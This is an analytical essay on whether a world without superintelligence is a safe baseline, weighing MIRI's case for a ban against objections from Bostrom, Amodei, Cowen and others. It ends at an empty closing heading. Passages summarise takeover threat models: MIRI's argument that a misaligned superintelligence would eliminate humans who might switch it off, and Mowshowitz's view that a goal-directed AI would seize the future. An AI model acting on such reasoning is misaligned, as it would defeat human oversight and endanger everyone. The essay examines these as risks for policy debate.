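# Is a world without advanced AI a safe alternative? The baseline in the pessimistic case for AI risk

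## The objection and the terms needed to judge it

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. No such system exists yet, but several companies are working towards one. Some researchers believe that success with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone on Earth, and they conclude that nobody should build superintelligence now or for a long time. Critics ask what would happen to humanity without superintelligence. People would still age and die, wars and pandemics would still happen, and other technologies would still grow more dangerous. If humanity's future without superintelligence would be short or bad, the case against building it is weaker than it looks.

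The pessimistic case is the argument that superintelligence built with present methods would probably end humanity, so nobody should build it now. The baseline is what would happen to humanity if nobody built superintelligence, either ever or for some stated time. The baseline objection is that the pessimistic case assumes, without argument, that the baseline is worthwhile and lasting.

### The pessimistic case

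MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, sets the reasoning out at length. Stripped down, it runs:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level, and systems of human-level generality will probably lead quickly to superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, and pursue them persistently.
3. Developers cannot at present choose those goals reliably.
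4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal to humanity.
5. So if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.
6. Therefore nobody should build it now.

For step 1, MIRI points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from no knowledge of the game to far beyond any human player in three days. For step 2, it argues that solving problems over a long horizon is more or less the same thing as pursuing a goal, because an AI that can finish a large engineering project must keep steering towards the result when circumstances change. Step 3 rests on how developers train modern AI. They use a procedure that adjusts a neural network until its behaviour scores well, and nobody can tell from the network what it is aiming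 at. MIRI compares this with natural selection, which "optimised" humans for passing on genes and produced creatures that like sweet and fatty food. For step 4, MIRI argues that people stand in the way of nearly any goal a system could have, because they might switch it off or use resources it needs. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at upward of 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

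Steps 1 to 5 concern what happens if somebody builds superintelligence. Step 6 concerns what people ought to do, and a recommendation needs a comparison. Let p be the probability that building ends in catastrophe, G the value of the future if building goes well, and B the value of the baseline, and count catastrophe as zero. Building then has the higher expected value when

(1 − p) × G > B, which is the same as p < 1 − B/G.

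Steps 1 to 5 all bear on p, but none of them bears on B. If B is small enough compared with G, building is still the better option even when p is large. The baseline objection targets this gap.

One can object to the formula itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, complain that nobody has asked the sick and dying, or their families and countrymen, whether they agree to the gamble. They make this complaint in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It does not obviously depend on B, since a surgeon who operates without consent does wrong even when the odds favour surgery. But it concerns who may decide, and leaves open what they should decide if asked.

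### The baseline objection and its forms

The objection has no recognised originator, and people who make one form of it need not accept the others. Bostrom (2026) states it very directly in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argues that both developing AI and forgoing it carry risks, so the choice is not between "a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture". He thinks the comparison with Russian roulette, which opponents of AI development often make, is misleading because a roulette player can avoid the danger by putting the revolver down. He compares the choice instead to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The surgery may kill the patient, but refusing it leaves a small daily risk of a fatal event, which accumulates over time.

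This analogy combines two forms of the objection. The mortality form is that everyone now alive will die without superintelligence, most of them within a few decades; Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day. The hazard form is that humanity as a whole faces continuing risks of destruction, which he expects to grow as other powerful technologies arrive. Either could be true without the other. A civilisation safe from destruction might last a million years while its members still died at eighty, and a people who had cured ageing might still destroy themselves in a war. Evidence that individuals are mortal therefore does not support the claim that civilisation is fragile, and a critic who makes both claims needs a separate argument for each.

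Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar-sounding charge in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The first part is Bostrom's objection that the baseline is worse than it need be. The second part is a claim that the baseline would never come about, because others will build AI if careful developers abstain. A worldwide ban that held would remove the worry about authoritarian powers but would not help Bostrom's heart patient.

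### Three things "a world without AI" can mean

The phrase "a world without advanced AI" is imprecise, since hardly anyone in the dispute wants a world with no AI. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, would use narrow AI to speed up medical research. Narrow AI is AI for a limited field, such as protein design, without general ability beyond the human level. The baseline is a world without superintelligence, but even with that meaning the phrase covers three different worlds.

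In the frozen present, today's wealth, peace, death rates and level of danger persist. Nobody forecasts this, but it is easy to picture when weighing a frightening new technology against ordinary life. In the continued trajectory, superintelligence never arrives and everything else goes on changing: medicine improves, populations age, weapons spread, and economies grow or stall. That world could turn out much better or much worse than the present. In later superintelligence, humanity waits, does something useful with the time, and then builds superintelligence. This baseline is a waiting period followed by another gamble, preferably at better odds.

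An argument can start by assuming one of these worlds and end with a conclusion about another. Bostrom's simplest model, for example, compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have on average 40 years left without it. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching at once increases expected life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

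The 97% figure does not apply to a twenty-year moratorium, because it came from a comparison with never launching superintelligence. A moratorium belongs to the world of later superintelligence, in which people who live through the wait still get the benefits. On the same assumptions (a constant yearly death risk of one in forty), about 61% of people now alive would survive the twenty years. Suppose, for illustration, that safety research has by then cut the risk of the launch to 10%. Expected remaining life under the moratorium is then about 16 years during the wait plus 0.61 × 0.9 × 1,400, or about 764 years, afterward. Launching at once beats this total of 780 years only if x is below about 44%.

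The threshold therefore falls from 97% to 44% when the alternative changes from "never" to "later". The whole difference comes from the assumed gain in safety, so if twenty years of waiting made AI no safer, the threshold would return to 97%. Bostrom does not switch between the two alternatives mid-argument, because he goes on to treat timing separately. Pessimists could make a similar switch by describing the comforts of a present that never changes and then defending a ban that lasts for centuries, during which conditions would change greatly.

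### Risk per year, risk once, and risk to whom

Delay means building superintelligence later, and relinquishment means never building it. Background risk is the chance per year of catastrophe from causes other than superintelligence, and transition risk is the one-off chance that building superintelligence ends in catastrophe. Relinquishment avoids transition risk but leaves humanity exposed to background risk permanently. Delay accepts background risk during the wait in the hope that transition risk will be smaller afterwards. If background risk is 0.1% a year (again only an illustration), the chance of catastrophe is about 2% over twenty years and about 63% over a thousand. Over unlimited time, any constant rate above zero makes catastrophe certain.

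Bostrom cites a 2021 model of this trade-off by Binder, in which the best time to stop waiting is when the proportional yearly improvement in safety has fallen to the level of the background risk. For example, if the chance of a safe transition is 50% and background risk is 0.1% a year, another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as it raises that chance by more than 0.05 percentage points. This threshold is low, but it rises in proportion to background risk, so any argument for delay depends heavily on estimates of that risk.

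How bad it is to wait also depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only for its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. On an impersonal view, possible future people count too, so the whole future is at stake. The mortality form of the objection is strong on the person-affecting view because every year of delay means tens of millions of deaths that superintelligence might have prevented. On the impersonal view, those deaths matter little compared with the survival of humanity over millions of years. Bostrom notes that he showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best on that view if they lower the risk of losing everything. He calculates the 97% in his new model on the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work.

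### Stagnation as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom's concept of existential catastrophe is deliberately wider than extinction. His 2013 article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. An existential catastrophe is either of these outcomes. Bostrom lists four ways it could happen, including permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

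By this definition, humanity fails if it never reaches technological maturity, even if it survives in comfort for as long as the Earth stays habitable. If technological maturity requires superintelligence, then never building superintelligence is itself an existential catastrophe, and a pessimist who recommends relinquishment to prevent one such catastrophe is recommending another. Delaying superintelligence avoids this problem, provided that the delay eventually ends.

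A definition cannot show that a long, comfortable and technologically modest future would be a disaster. That is a value judgement, and one can reject it while still using "existential risk" for extinction and its near equivalents. MIRI does roughly that when it describes existential risk as the risk of human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Yet Yudkowsky and Soares are close to Bostrom on that judgement. They would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, and they call "now or never" a false dichotomy.

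### The proposals as of December 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better AI algorithms. Bostrom points out that their draft treaty has no end date, although they seem to favour eventually building superintelligence with the help of genetically engineered geniuses, after a presumably very long delay. They are therefore proposing a delay of unstated length, and it is impossible to say how much background risk the world would face during the delay without knowing how long it would last.

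A 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The letter had over 50,000 signatories when *AISN 65 Measuring Automation and Superintelligence* reported it.

Requests from inside the industry are much smaller. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the United States government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not specify how long any slowdown should last and, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted while endorsing the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they did not yet ask for one.

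Amodei went further in September. He argued that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time making systems safe. He would not halt training. He proposes outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a follow-up at the end of November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines legislation that includes a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors.

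The delays under that speed limit are short. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help to improve later ones, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopeless. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure, and says the driver needs to stop.

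Häggström assumes that six more generations of models separate the take-off of self-improvement from the level that worries him, an assumption he considers optimistic. Waiting periods of 14 days each would add twelve weeks in total, while periods of 60 to 90 days each would add between one year and a year and a half, close to what Amodei asked for in September. These totals are upper limits, because work with older models could continue during each wait.

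Amodei's rejection of a pause is also less clear than it sounds. He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz reads the worry about authoritarian states as an objection to a pause by America or Anthropic alone. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause that bound everyone would be desirable. The answer would show whether Amodei thinks the baseline is bad or only unattainable.

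Among the companies, OpenAI has come closest to accepting relinquishment, though only conditionally. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, also from late November, proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, to be loosened as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI says it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control over the future, but in the same statement it says that continuing to build smarter AI is imperative.

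## What the pessimists assume about a world without superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares, the best-known advocates of a ban on superintelligence, want to postpone it rather than give it up permanently. They write that they "dream of wonderful transhumanist futures", in which technology takes people far beyond present human limits. Yudkowsky spent several years hoping to create AI as quickly as possible, until he recognised that alignment, the work of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, would not happen automatically. Their dispute with the AI companies is therefore about when and under what conditions to build superintelligence, and their baseline is a period of waiting.

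### Waiting as a means

The pessimists argue that rushing to build superintelligence would secure none of its benefits, because a system built soon would kill everyone. They think humanity could instead take the time to learn how to build it properly before doing so, and they therefore call "now or never" a false dichotomy. A critic who compares building superintelligence now with permanent stagnation is using an alternative that the pessimists also reject.

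In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a ban on advanced AI could not be permanent. Given enough time, they expect researchers to find much more efficient ways of making AI, or a rogue actor to get round the ban. They would also oppose a permanent ban that worked. They guess that holding humanity at its present level of competence forever would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". Even without such control, they would consider it a poor choice, because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

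The pessimists hope to use the time gained from a global stop to make people cleverer. Scientists normally learn by trial and error, but a failed attempt to align a superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it, so more years of ordinary science might not be enough. They want biotechnology to produce researchers so able that they would never predict an engineering project would finish on time and under budget unless it really would. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking, in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), that this is his favourite plan with or without a global stop. He compared today's alignment researchers to alchemists in the year 1100 who must turn lead into gold or everybody dies. A nuclear reactor can do it, he said, but asking the alchemists for their best idea would be no use.

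Yudkowsky and Soares have thought about what follows a ban. They expect it to end and have a preference about how, but they have written much less about whether civilisation would last until then.

### The people whom delay would cost

"Delaying superintelligence literally costs lives," Yudkowsky and Soares write, but they withdraw this concession by adding that it would do so "if it weren't for the fact that superintelligence kills exactly the same people". Their argument would be conclusive if superintelligence were certain to kill everyone.

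If a launch has any chance of going well, delay leaves some people worse off. Suppose a woman of 85 has a month to live, and her great-grandson is healthy. Suppose also that a launch today has a 10% chance of going well, and that a superintelligence with good goals could cure her in time. The launch then raises her chance of a long life from almost nothing to 10%, and lowers his from nearly 100% to 10%. A failed launch kills them both, but she loses at most a month. The case for delay has to be that he would lose far more from a launch than she would gain.

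Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that she is probably better off without the launch. They point to ordinary medical research, narrow AI that speeds it up, and the preservation of her brain until medicine can revive her. They give the same advice, with less sympathy, to people who would risk everyone else's life for a chance at their own immortality. This reply is a claim about how good the baseline is. The alternatives must be more likely to save the dying woman than superintelligence is to go well. MIRI puts the chance of superintelligence going well below 10% unless governments act, so on its figures the alternatives need not be very good, but they would have to be excellent for someone who puts that chance at 90%.

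The complaint that nobody has asked the sick or their families applies to a ban as well, since a treaty that delays a possible cure for thirty years imposes that delay on the dying without asking them. A defender of the ban could answer that exposing people to a new danger requires their consent, while withholding an untried cure does not. That moral position is respectable, but it needs its own argument.

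They compare anyone who would take the gamble to someone who finds life at high altitude uncomfortable and jumps off a cliff instead of looking for another way down. The comparison assumes that staying on the mountain is merely uncomfortable and that there is another way down. Bostrom's heart patient, who could die any day without an operation, has a much more urgent reason to act. Still, even a climber who is running out of oxygen should look for a path before he jumps if the fall is almost certain to kill him. The comparison is persuasive because the fall is so deadly. Someone who thinks humanity could survive superintelligence will also want to know how dangerous the world is without it.

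### What they leave unargued

Let s be the chance that civilisation comes through the wait still able to build superintelligence, and q the chance that the later attempt ends in catastrophe. As before, p is the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds it now. If we ignore whatever the waiting years are worth in themselves, waiting is better when

s × (1 − q) > 1 − p.

MIRI argues at length that p is high, and it also argues that cleverer researchers could make q much lower. It says little about s. If p is 90%, this hardly matters, because even if q were 50%, s would only have to exceed 20% for waiting to be the better choice.

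But MIRI's own staff want the conclusion to hold at much lower values of p. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a worldwide halt. If p is 10%, s has to exceed 90% even if the later attempt carries no risk. Over a thirty-year wait, background risk would have to stay below about 0.35% a year. They support the 10% claim by noting that regulators take stringent precautions against far smaller risks, for instance in the nuclear industry. But when a regulator refuses to license a reactor, people can get electricity elsewhere. The comparison applies to superintelligence only if humanity is reasonably safe while it waits, and that assumption needs an argument.

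Yudkowsky and Soares call nuclear war and bioterrorism "real threats" in *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?* They consider superintelligence uniquely pressing because of the money behind it, noting that investors are not putting tens of billions of dollars into superviruses and private companies are not competing to build ever larger nuclear weapons. They think a child born in the United States today is more likely to die from AI than to graduate from high school. If they mean death before the usual age of graduation, that implies roughly a 50% chance of dying from AI within eighteen years, or nearly 4% a year. Few people would put the yearly risk of human extinction from nuclear war or pandemics anywhere near that.

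This ranking assumes that the world goes on building AI. A successful ban would remove most of the danger from AI but leave the other dangers in place, and their combined risk would grow for as long as the ban lasted. Yudkowsky and Soares do not estimate that combined risk. Another supporter of a ban, quoted by the research centre Imagining the Digital Future in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, argues that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". This is true of extinction from any cause, including an engineered virus in the twentieth year of a ban.

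A halt would probably lower some of the other risks. Scher and colleagues list AI-assisted biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and wars provoked by new AI capabilities among the dangers a halt would reduce, though they think humanity could probably survive these. If they are right, background risk under a halt would be lower than in a world where AI keeps improving but never reaches superintelligence.

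Two features of the plan could raise the risk again. The first is its reliance on biotechnology. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that enhancing human intelligence would pose no serious risk to the world. That may be true of the enhancement itself, but the plan requires biotechnology to advance for decades, and much of the knowledge that helps biologists edit human genes also helps them edit viruses. Scher and colleagues themselves name biological weapons as a possible case in which attack is cheap and defence is infeasibly difficult.

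Enforcing a ban could also cause the kind of war that humanity would have to avoid during the wait. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book, would let states sabotage or bomb AI facilities in any country that is trying to build superintelligence, including countries that never joined. The draft describes such attacks as escalatory, reserves them for a last resort and forbids member states to retaliate, but it cannot bind a nuclear-armed state that stays outside the treaty. Soares defended the idea on Clearer Thinking by pointing to the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, and said that superintelligence is "more lethal than a nuclear exchange". He does not estimate how likely a ban is to cause such a war.

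Slow decline gets even less attention. When the host of Clearer Thinking asked about people who see superintelligence as the way out of poverty and the climate crisis, Soares replied that it could solve many problems if people first worked out how to point it in the right direction. He did not discuss how poverty or the climate would develop in the meantime. He mentioned falling birth rates only to illustrate how evolved creatures can drift from what evolution selected them for.

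The charge that the pessimists leave an assumption unexamined is therefore about half right. Yudkowsky and Soares have examined where the wait should lead and rejected waiting forever. But they assume, without much argument, that civilisation will survive the wait in good enough condition to reach that goal.

### How long a halt could hold

One limit on the wait comes from AI research itself. In MIRI's analysis of the problem, Scher and colleagues propose banning any training run that uses more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. But they cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train an AI to a given level by a factor of three every year. After ten years at that rate, training that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take less than 2 × 10¹⁹. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues conclude that any regime short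 of a draconian one could survive only a few years of such progress.

They therefore want to ban the research as well as the large training runs. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, similarly suggests limits on publishing training algorithms and on improving computing hardware. The length of the delay would depend on how well this worked. If a research ban slowed progress so that the computation needed fell only threefold per decade, it would still fall 27-fold in thirty years.

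Even research meant to make AI safer could reduce the time available. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that scientists who study existing models would partially understand them long before they fully understood them. They think this partial understanding would be enough to build much more efficient AI, but not enough to align it.

The halt that Scher and colleagues proposed in November 2025 would let people keep using existing models and let developers keep working on self-driving cars and other narrow systems. But they warn that if a model that can substantially automate AI research already exists, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how developers train it. A year later, AI companies were openly arguing about how far new models should help to build their successors, so a halt that began now might have to be stricter than the one they drafted.

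### A treaty with no end date

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would therefore ban even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence, which would have that ability even if it never used it. The treaty has "unlimited duration" and would be hard to end deliberately. An international agency could adjust the limits on computing power by majority vote of its council, but lifting the basic prohibition would require an amendment that every member state accepts.

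Leaving the treaty would not help a country that believed it had solved alignment. It could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making more. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other states could still attack its facilities.

Yudkowsky and Soares include a review conference every three years in their draft treaty, which they present as an illustration by people with no expertise in international law. They also note that treaties of unlimited duration sometimes end. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a ban of unlimited duration on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and the United States withdrew in 2019. But withdrawal by a major power is a poor way to end a ban on superintelligence, because the country that withdraws may be the one in the greatest hurry to build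 it.

These pessimists say that a permanent ban would be a mistake, but their draft treaty would let any one government make the ban permanent, at least on paper. They expect such a ban to break down eventually, so a treaty with no end would more probably lead to a secret or reckless project than to stagnation. They do not say how the treaty could end before that happened.

Scher and colleagues come closer to an answer. Their proposed agreement starts with an executive council of the United States and China, and only a few countries have to approve changes, so that it stays flexible. They suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems, and experts would have to agree that the methods work. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project would then proceed with caution.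 Political leaders might add requirements about unemployment or the concentration of power. Each added condition would make the later attempt to build superintelligence safer or fairer, but would also delay it.

### From two years to several centuries

Supporters of a halt disagree widely about how long it should last. Some think two years, or at most a decade, would be enough if AI systems did most of the safety research, because many copies working fast could do years of human labour in months. Scher and colleagues reply that this might work for a sufficiently cautious developer but would be "an irresponsible gamble". Early systems might be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones might be too dangerous to rely on.

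The pessimists write of postponing superintelligence for "potentially decades", but elsewhere list "halting for decades" among the parts of their plan they consider necessary. An agreement that can last for decades if required is a smaller commitment than one that must last that long. Soares said on Clearer Thinking that he would have "a little bit of hope" if humanity had thirty years, because enhanced humans might exist by then and solve the problem quickly. But he and Yudkowsky describe enhancement technology as "still in its infancy" in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, so thirty years may not be enough.

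MIRI has gone further in *The Problem*, saying that alignment could easily take "multiple generations of researchers" and that the world is extremely unlikely to have that much time. At the extreme, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has suggested a pause of a few centuries, though he concedes that humanity may be unable to impose one. He wanted to remind people that AI may be a transition on the scale of the evolution of multicellular life, and that such transitions normally take hundreds of thousands of years or more.

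The table shows how much these differences matter. It gives the chance of at least one catastrophe during the wait at two constant levels of background risk, both chosen only for illustration.

| Length of wait | Who has it in mind | Background risk 0.1% a year | Background risk 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Supporters of a short halt (lower end) | 0.2% | 2% |
| 10 years | Supporters of a short halt (upper end) | 1% | 10% |
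| 30 years | Soares, for human enhancement | 3% | 26% |
| 75 years | MIRI, taking three generations of 25 years | 7% | 53% |
| 300 years | Miller, taking "a few centuries" as three | 26% | 95% |

A supporter of a two-year halt can ignore background risk at either level, but for Miller the level determines whether civilisation is likely to survive the halt. Yet most of these proposals base the length of the halt on how long the safety work would take, and none bases it on how long civilisation can safely wait. Somebody who thinks alignment is very hard will ask for a long halt whether the world outside AI is stable or unstable.

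The advocates have a practical reason to leave open how long a ban should last. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, Yudkowsky and Soares welcome anyone who wants to end the rapid development of smarter-than-human AI, whatever their other causes, because they think a ban will fail if only people who agree on everything can act together. People who want a two-year ban and people who want one lasting three centuries can support the same treaty today. They would disagree once some of them judged it safe to start building, and under the draft treaty a single government that still wanted to wait could keep the ban in force.

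## The argument that the stable present is ending anyway

Supporters of a long halt have to assume that civilisation can stay reasonably stable while it lasts. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argued in March 2023 that this stability was about to end whatever people decided about AI. His post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, appeared on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog he co-founded. The blogger Scott Alexander, who is much more worried about AI than Cowen, is also pessimistic about the baseline, but for different reasons, and he has given numerical estimates for it.

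### A bubble outside history

Cowen writes that for his whole life and a little longer, Americans have had hegemony over much of the world, relative physical safety, and no truly radical technological change. Only people who remember the Second World War or were drafted for Korea or Vietnam have lived under other conditions. The rest, he argues, have lived in a bubble "outside of history", and hardly any of them are ready for history to start moving again.

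Cowen thinks this period of stability is about to end. AI is a radical technological change, and biomedicine may turn out to be another. American hegemony is under increasing strain, though he says much depends on Ukraine and Taiwan, and "we don't know" how they will fare. He concludes that "ongoing stasis" is not an option. Since we are leaving the old stability anyway, he thinks we should ask whether we will "at least get something for our trouble". On this view, a society that does nothing about AI will still go through the upheaval, quite possibly without gaining anything from it.

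Cowen's model for what comes next is the printing press. It enabled the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also brought the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and Cowen counts the wars of religion and the bloody seventeenth century among its harms. He still thinks that anyone replaying history would take the press "in a heartbeat", because the alternative was poverty, squalor and more conquerors like Genghis Khan.

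Nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw these effects, and Cowen infers that nobody can foresee the long-term or even medium-term effects of AI. He recommends answering predictions of a high risk of extinction with "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely, rather than with arguments about how AI works. He still supports alignment research, as he would support improving any technology, and has funded some of it.

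He weighs several benefits against this uncertainty. AI would make intelligence more freely available, help with other existential risks and prolong American hegemony a little, since Americans lead the field. He expects that if America waited, it would face a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He sees no prospect of an international agreement when governments cannot make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine.

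Cowen also asks what kind of civilisation turns away from more intelligence, and wonders whether such a society might perish "with or without AI". This suggests that whatever made a society refuse AI would ruin it in other ways too, but he offers no evidence for it. The leading pessimists also don't oppose more intelligence in general, since Yudkowsky and Soares want to use the halt to make people cleverer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who would also be glad to make every adult and child more intelligent, replied to Cowen that a civilisation refuses to build alien minds it cannot control because it wants to survive.

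### What would change without AI

Cowen says that stability is ending "anyway", but his main reason is AI itself. Stopping AI would remove the largest source of the technological upheaval he describes, although biomedicine, which he mentions and sets aside, would remain. The arrival of AI therefore cannot show that a world without advanced AI would be unstable. It can show at most that no such world is coming, because nobody will manage to enforce a ban.

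In the summer of 2026, Cowen wrote in The Free Press that a friend had asked him what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI. His answer was "Not much." Even if some of the big AI companies went bankrupt, he expects the foundations of their models to survive and grow, as Amazon and Google grew after the dot-com crash. If he is right, a world without advanced AI is unattainable, but that does not make it a bad baseline.

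American hegemony could end even if nobody trained another model, so its possible end is better evidence about the baseline. But here Cowen only says that the danger is growing, and he is thinking of Americans. Many other countries had wars and revolutions during the decades he describes as a bubble. Humanity also survived the seventeenth century, his own example of a time of upheaval. A return to such times might be miserable, but humanity could still have a very valuable future. To show that the baseline is poor for humanity as a whole, Cowen would need evidence that wars or pandemics without AI are likely to wreck civilisation, and he gives none.

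Mowshowitz doubts that American hegemony was keeping Americans safe. He credits their safety mostly to other advances and to a willingness to give up almost anything for it. He notes that people outside America also live very safely, and he does not expect the end of American dominance to put him in physical danger. He also thinks major historical change was under way well before 2023. The spring of 2020, when governments shut down ordinary life because of covid, seems to him about as fast and large a change as any on record, and nearly all for the worse.

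Noah Smith, another economics blogger, likes Cowen's conclusion but disputes the claim that there had been no radical change. In *How technology has already changed the world in my lifetime* (2023), on his blog Noahpinion, he compares the present with his childhood in 1990. Dating apps have overtaken friends and work as the main way couples meet. Satellite navigation has almost eliminated the danger of getting lost, which people had spent thousands of years guarding against with landmarks, maps and road names. An online mob can now punish a 35-year-old man for something he wrote as a teenager.

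The economist Paul Krugman pointed out in 2011 that the American kitchen changed far more between 1918 and 1957 than it did afterwards. Smith answers that the later changes were in how people use their attention and form relationships, and that productivity statistics barely capture these changes.

If Smith is right, Americans have already lived through decades of radical change while staying physically safe, and the end of "stasis" is a smaller break than Cowen suggests. Dating apps are poor evidence of how a society would cope with a new kind of weapon, but Smith's examples show that a frozen present is an unrealistic baseline, with or without AI.

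### Whether an agnostic can make this argument

Cowen holds both that stability is ending and that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of radical technology. These claims are compatible because he allows that people can make imperfect short-term forecasts, and he expects the stasis to end "probably pretty soon". Predicting that things will change also takes less knowledge than predicting what they will become.

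To get from upheaval to the advice that "we should take the plunge", Cowen has to compare two long-run futures. He expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, and he thinks a society that does nothing may well get nothing in return. But he also says that nobody can make forecasts of this kind. If so, we know neither p, the chance that building superintelligence ends in catastrophe, nor B, the value of the baseline, and the comparison favours neither course.

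Cowen might answer that we should presume in favour of new technology, since fire and printing turned out well on balance. But the historical record could not include an invention that killed everybody, because nobody would have survived to record it. The argument also assumes that AI is the same sort of thing as fire and printing, which the pessimists deny. Mowshowitz agrees with Cowen about printing and nearly every other invention of the past 10,000 years, but thinks AI is different because it is a new source of intelligence, likely to be stronger and faster than people's own.

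Alexander attacks the appeal to uncertainty in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy of his title is to say that a situation is completely uncertain and that it will therefore be fine. He looks for a stronger argument that Cowen might have meant and finds three candidates, none of which he thinks works:

- **Humanity hardly ever comes close to dying out, so only strong evidence should raise the estimate.** Alexander replies that the starting estimate depends on the comparison. About a hundred major inventions since agriculture have left humanity alive, which suggests a risk near zero. But he also counts about a dozen occasions on which an ancestral human species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and says that the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a risk near 100%.
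- **Extinction is only one of many possible outcomes.** Alexander imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. One could list dozens of things the aliens might want, from uranium to religious converts, and a longer list would not make the ship any safer.
- **A danger that nobody has proved counts as zero.** He recalls doctors at the start of the covid pandemic who, having no studies of whether the virus spread between people, told the public to relax.

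At the time, Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%. He complains that Cowen calls the risk a "distant possibility" without saying whether that means 1% or 33%. Alexander's own rule is to give a statement a probability of 50% when totally uncertain about it. This rule has the same weakness he had just identified in counting scenarios, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. "Extinct or not" gives extinction a probability of one half, while "extinct, diminished or flourishing" gives it one third. He is still right that ignorance does not justify a low probability, which is all his argument requires.

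But Alexander does not answer the argument about stability. He quotes Cowen's agnostic passages and skips the paragraphs on stasis, where Cowen claims that people face radical uncertainty whichever way they choose. Cowen reportedly complained that neither Alexander nor Mowshowitz applied historical analysis or addressed his argument about China. The complaint about China is fair to Alexander's post but not to Mowshowitz's, which discusses the race with China at some length.

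Mowshowitz accepts that the details are unforeseeable but thinks the general result can be predicted. If people create something cleverer and faster than themselves that can copy itself, and somebody gives it a goal, he expects it to take control of the future. He compares this with fire, from which somebody could have correctly predicted that humans would multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals value, without foreseeing steam engines or cities.

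He adds that real agnosticism should make people more afraid, because most possible arrangements of matter contain nothing that anyone values. This inference is hasty, because developers train an AI on human writing and reward it for behaviour they like, rather than picking one at random from all possible minds. Whether this is enough to avoid such an outcome is a dispute about p, which agnosticism cannot settle for either side.

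### Stasis, the plunge and other choices

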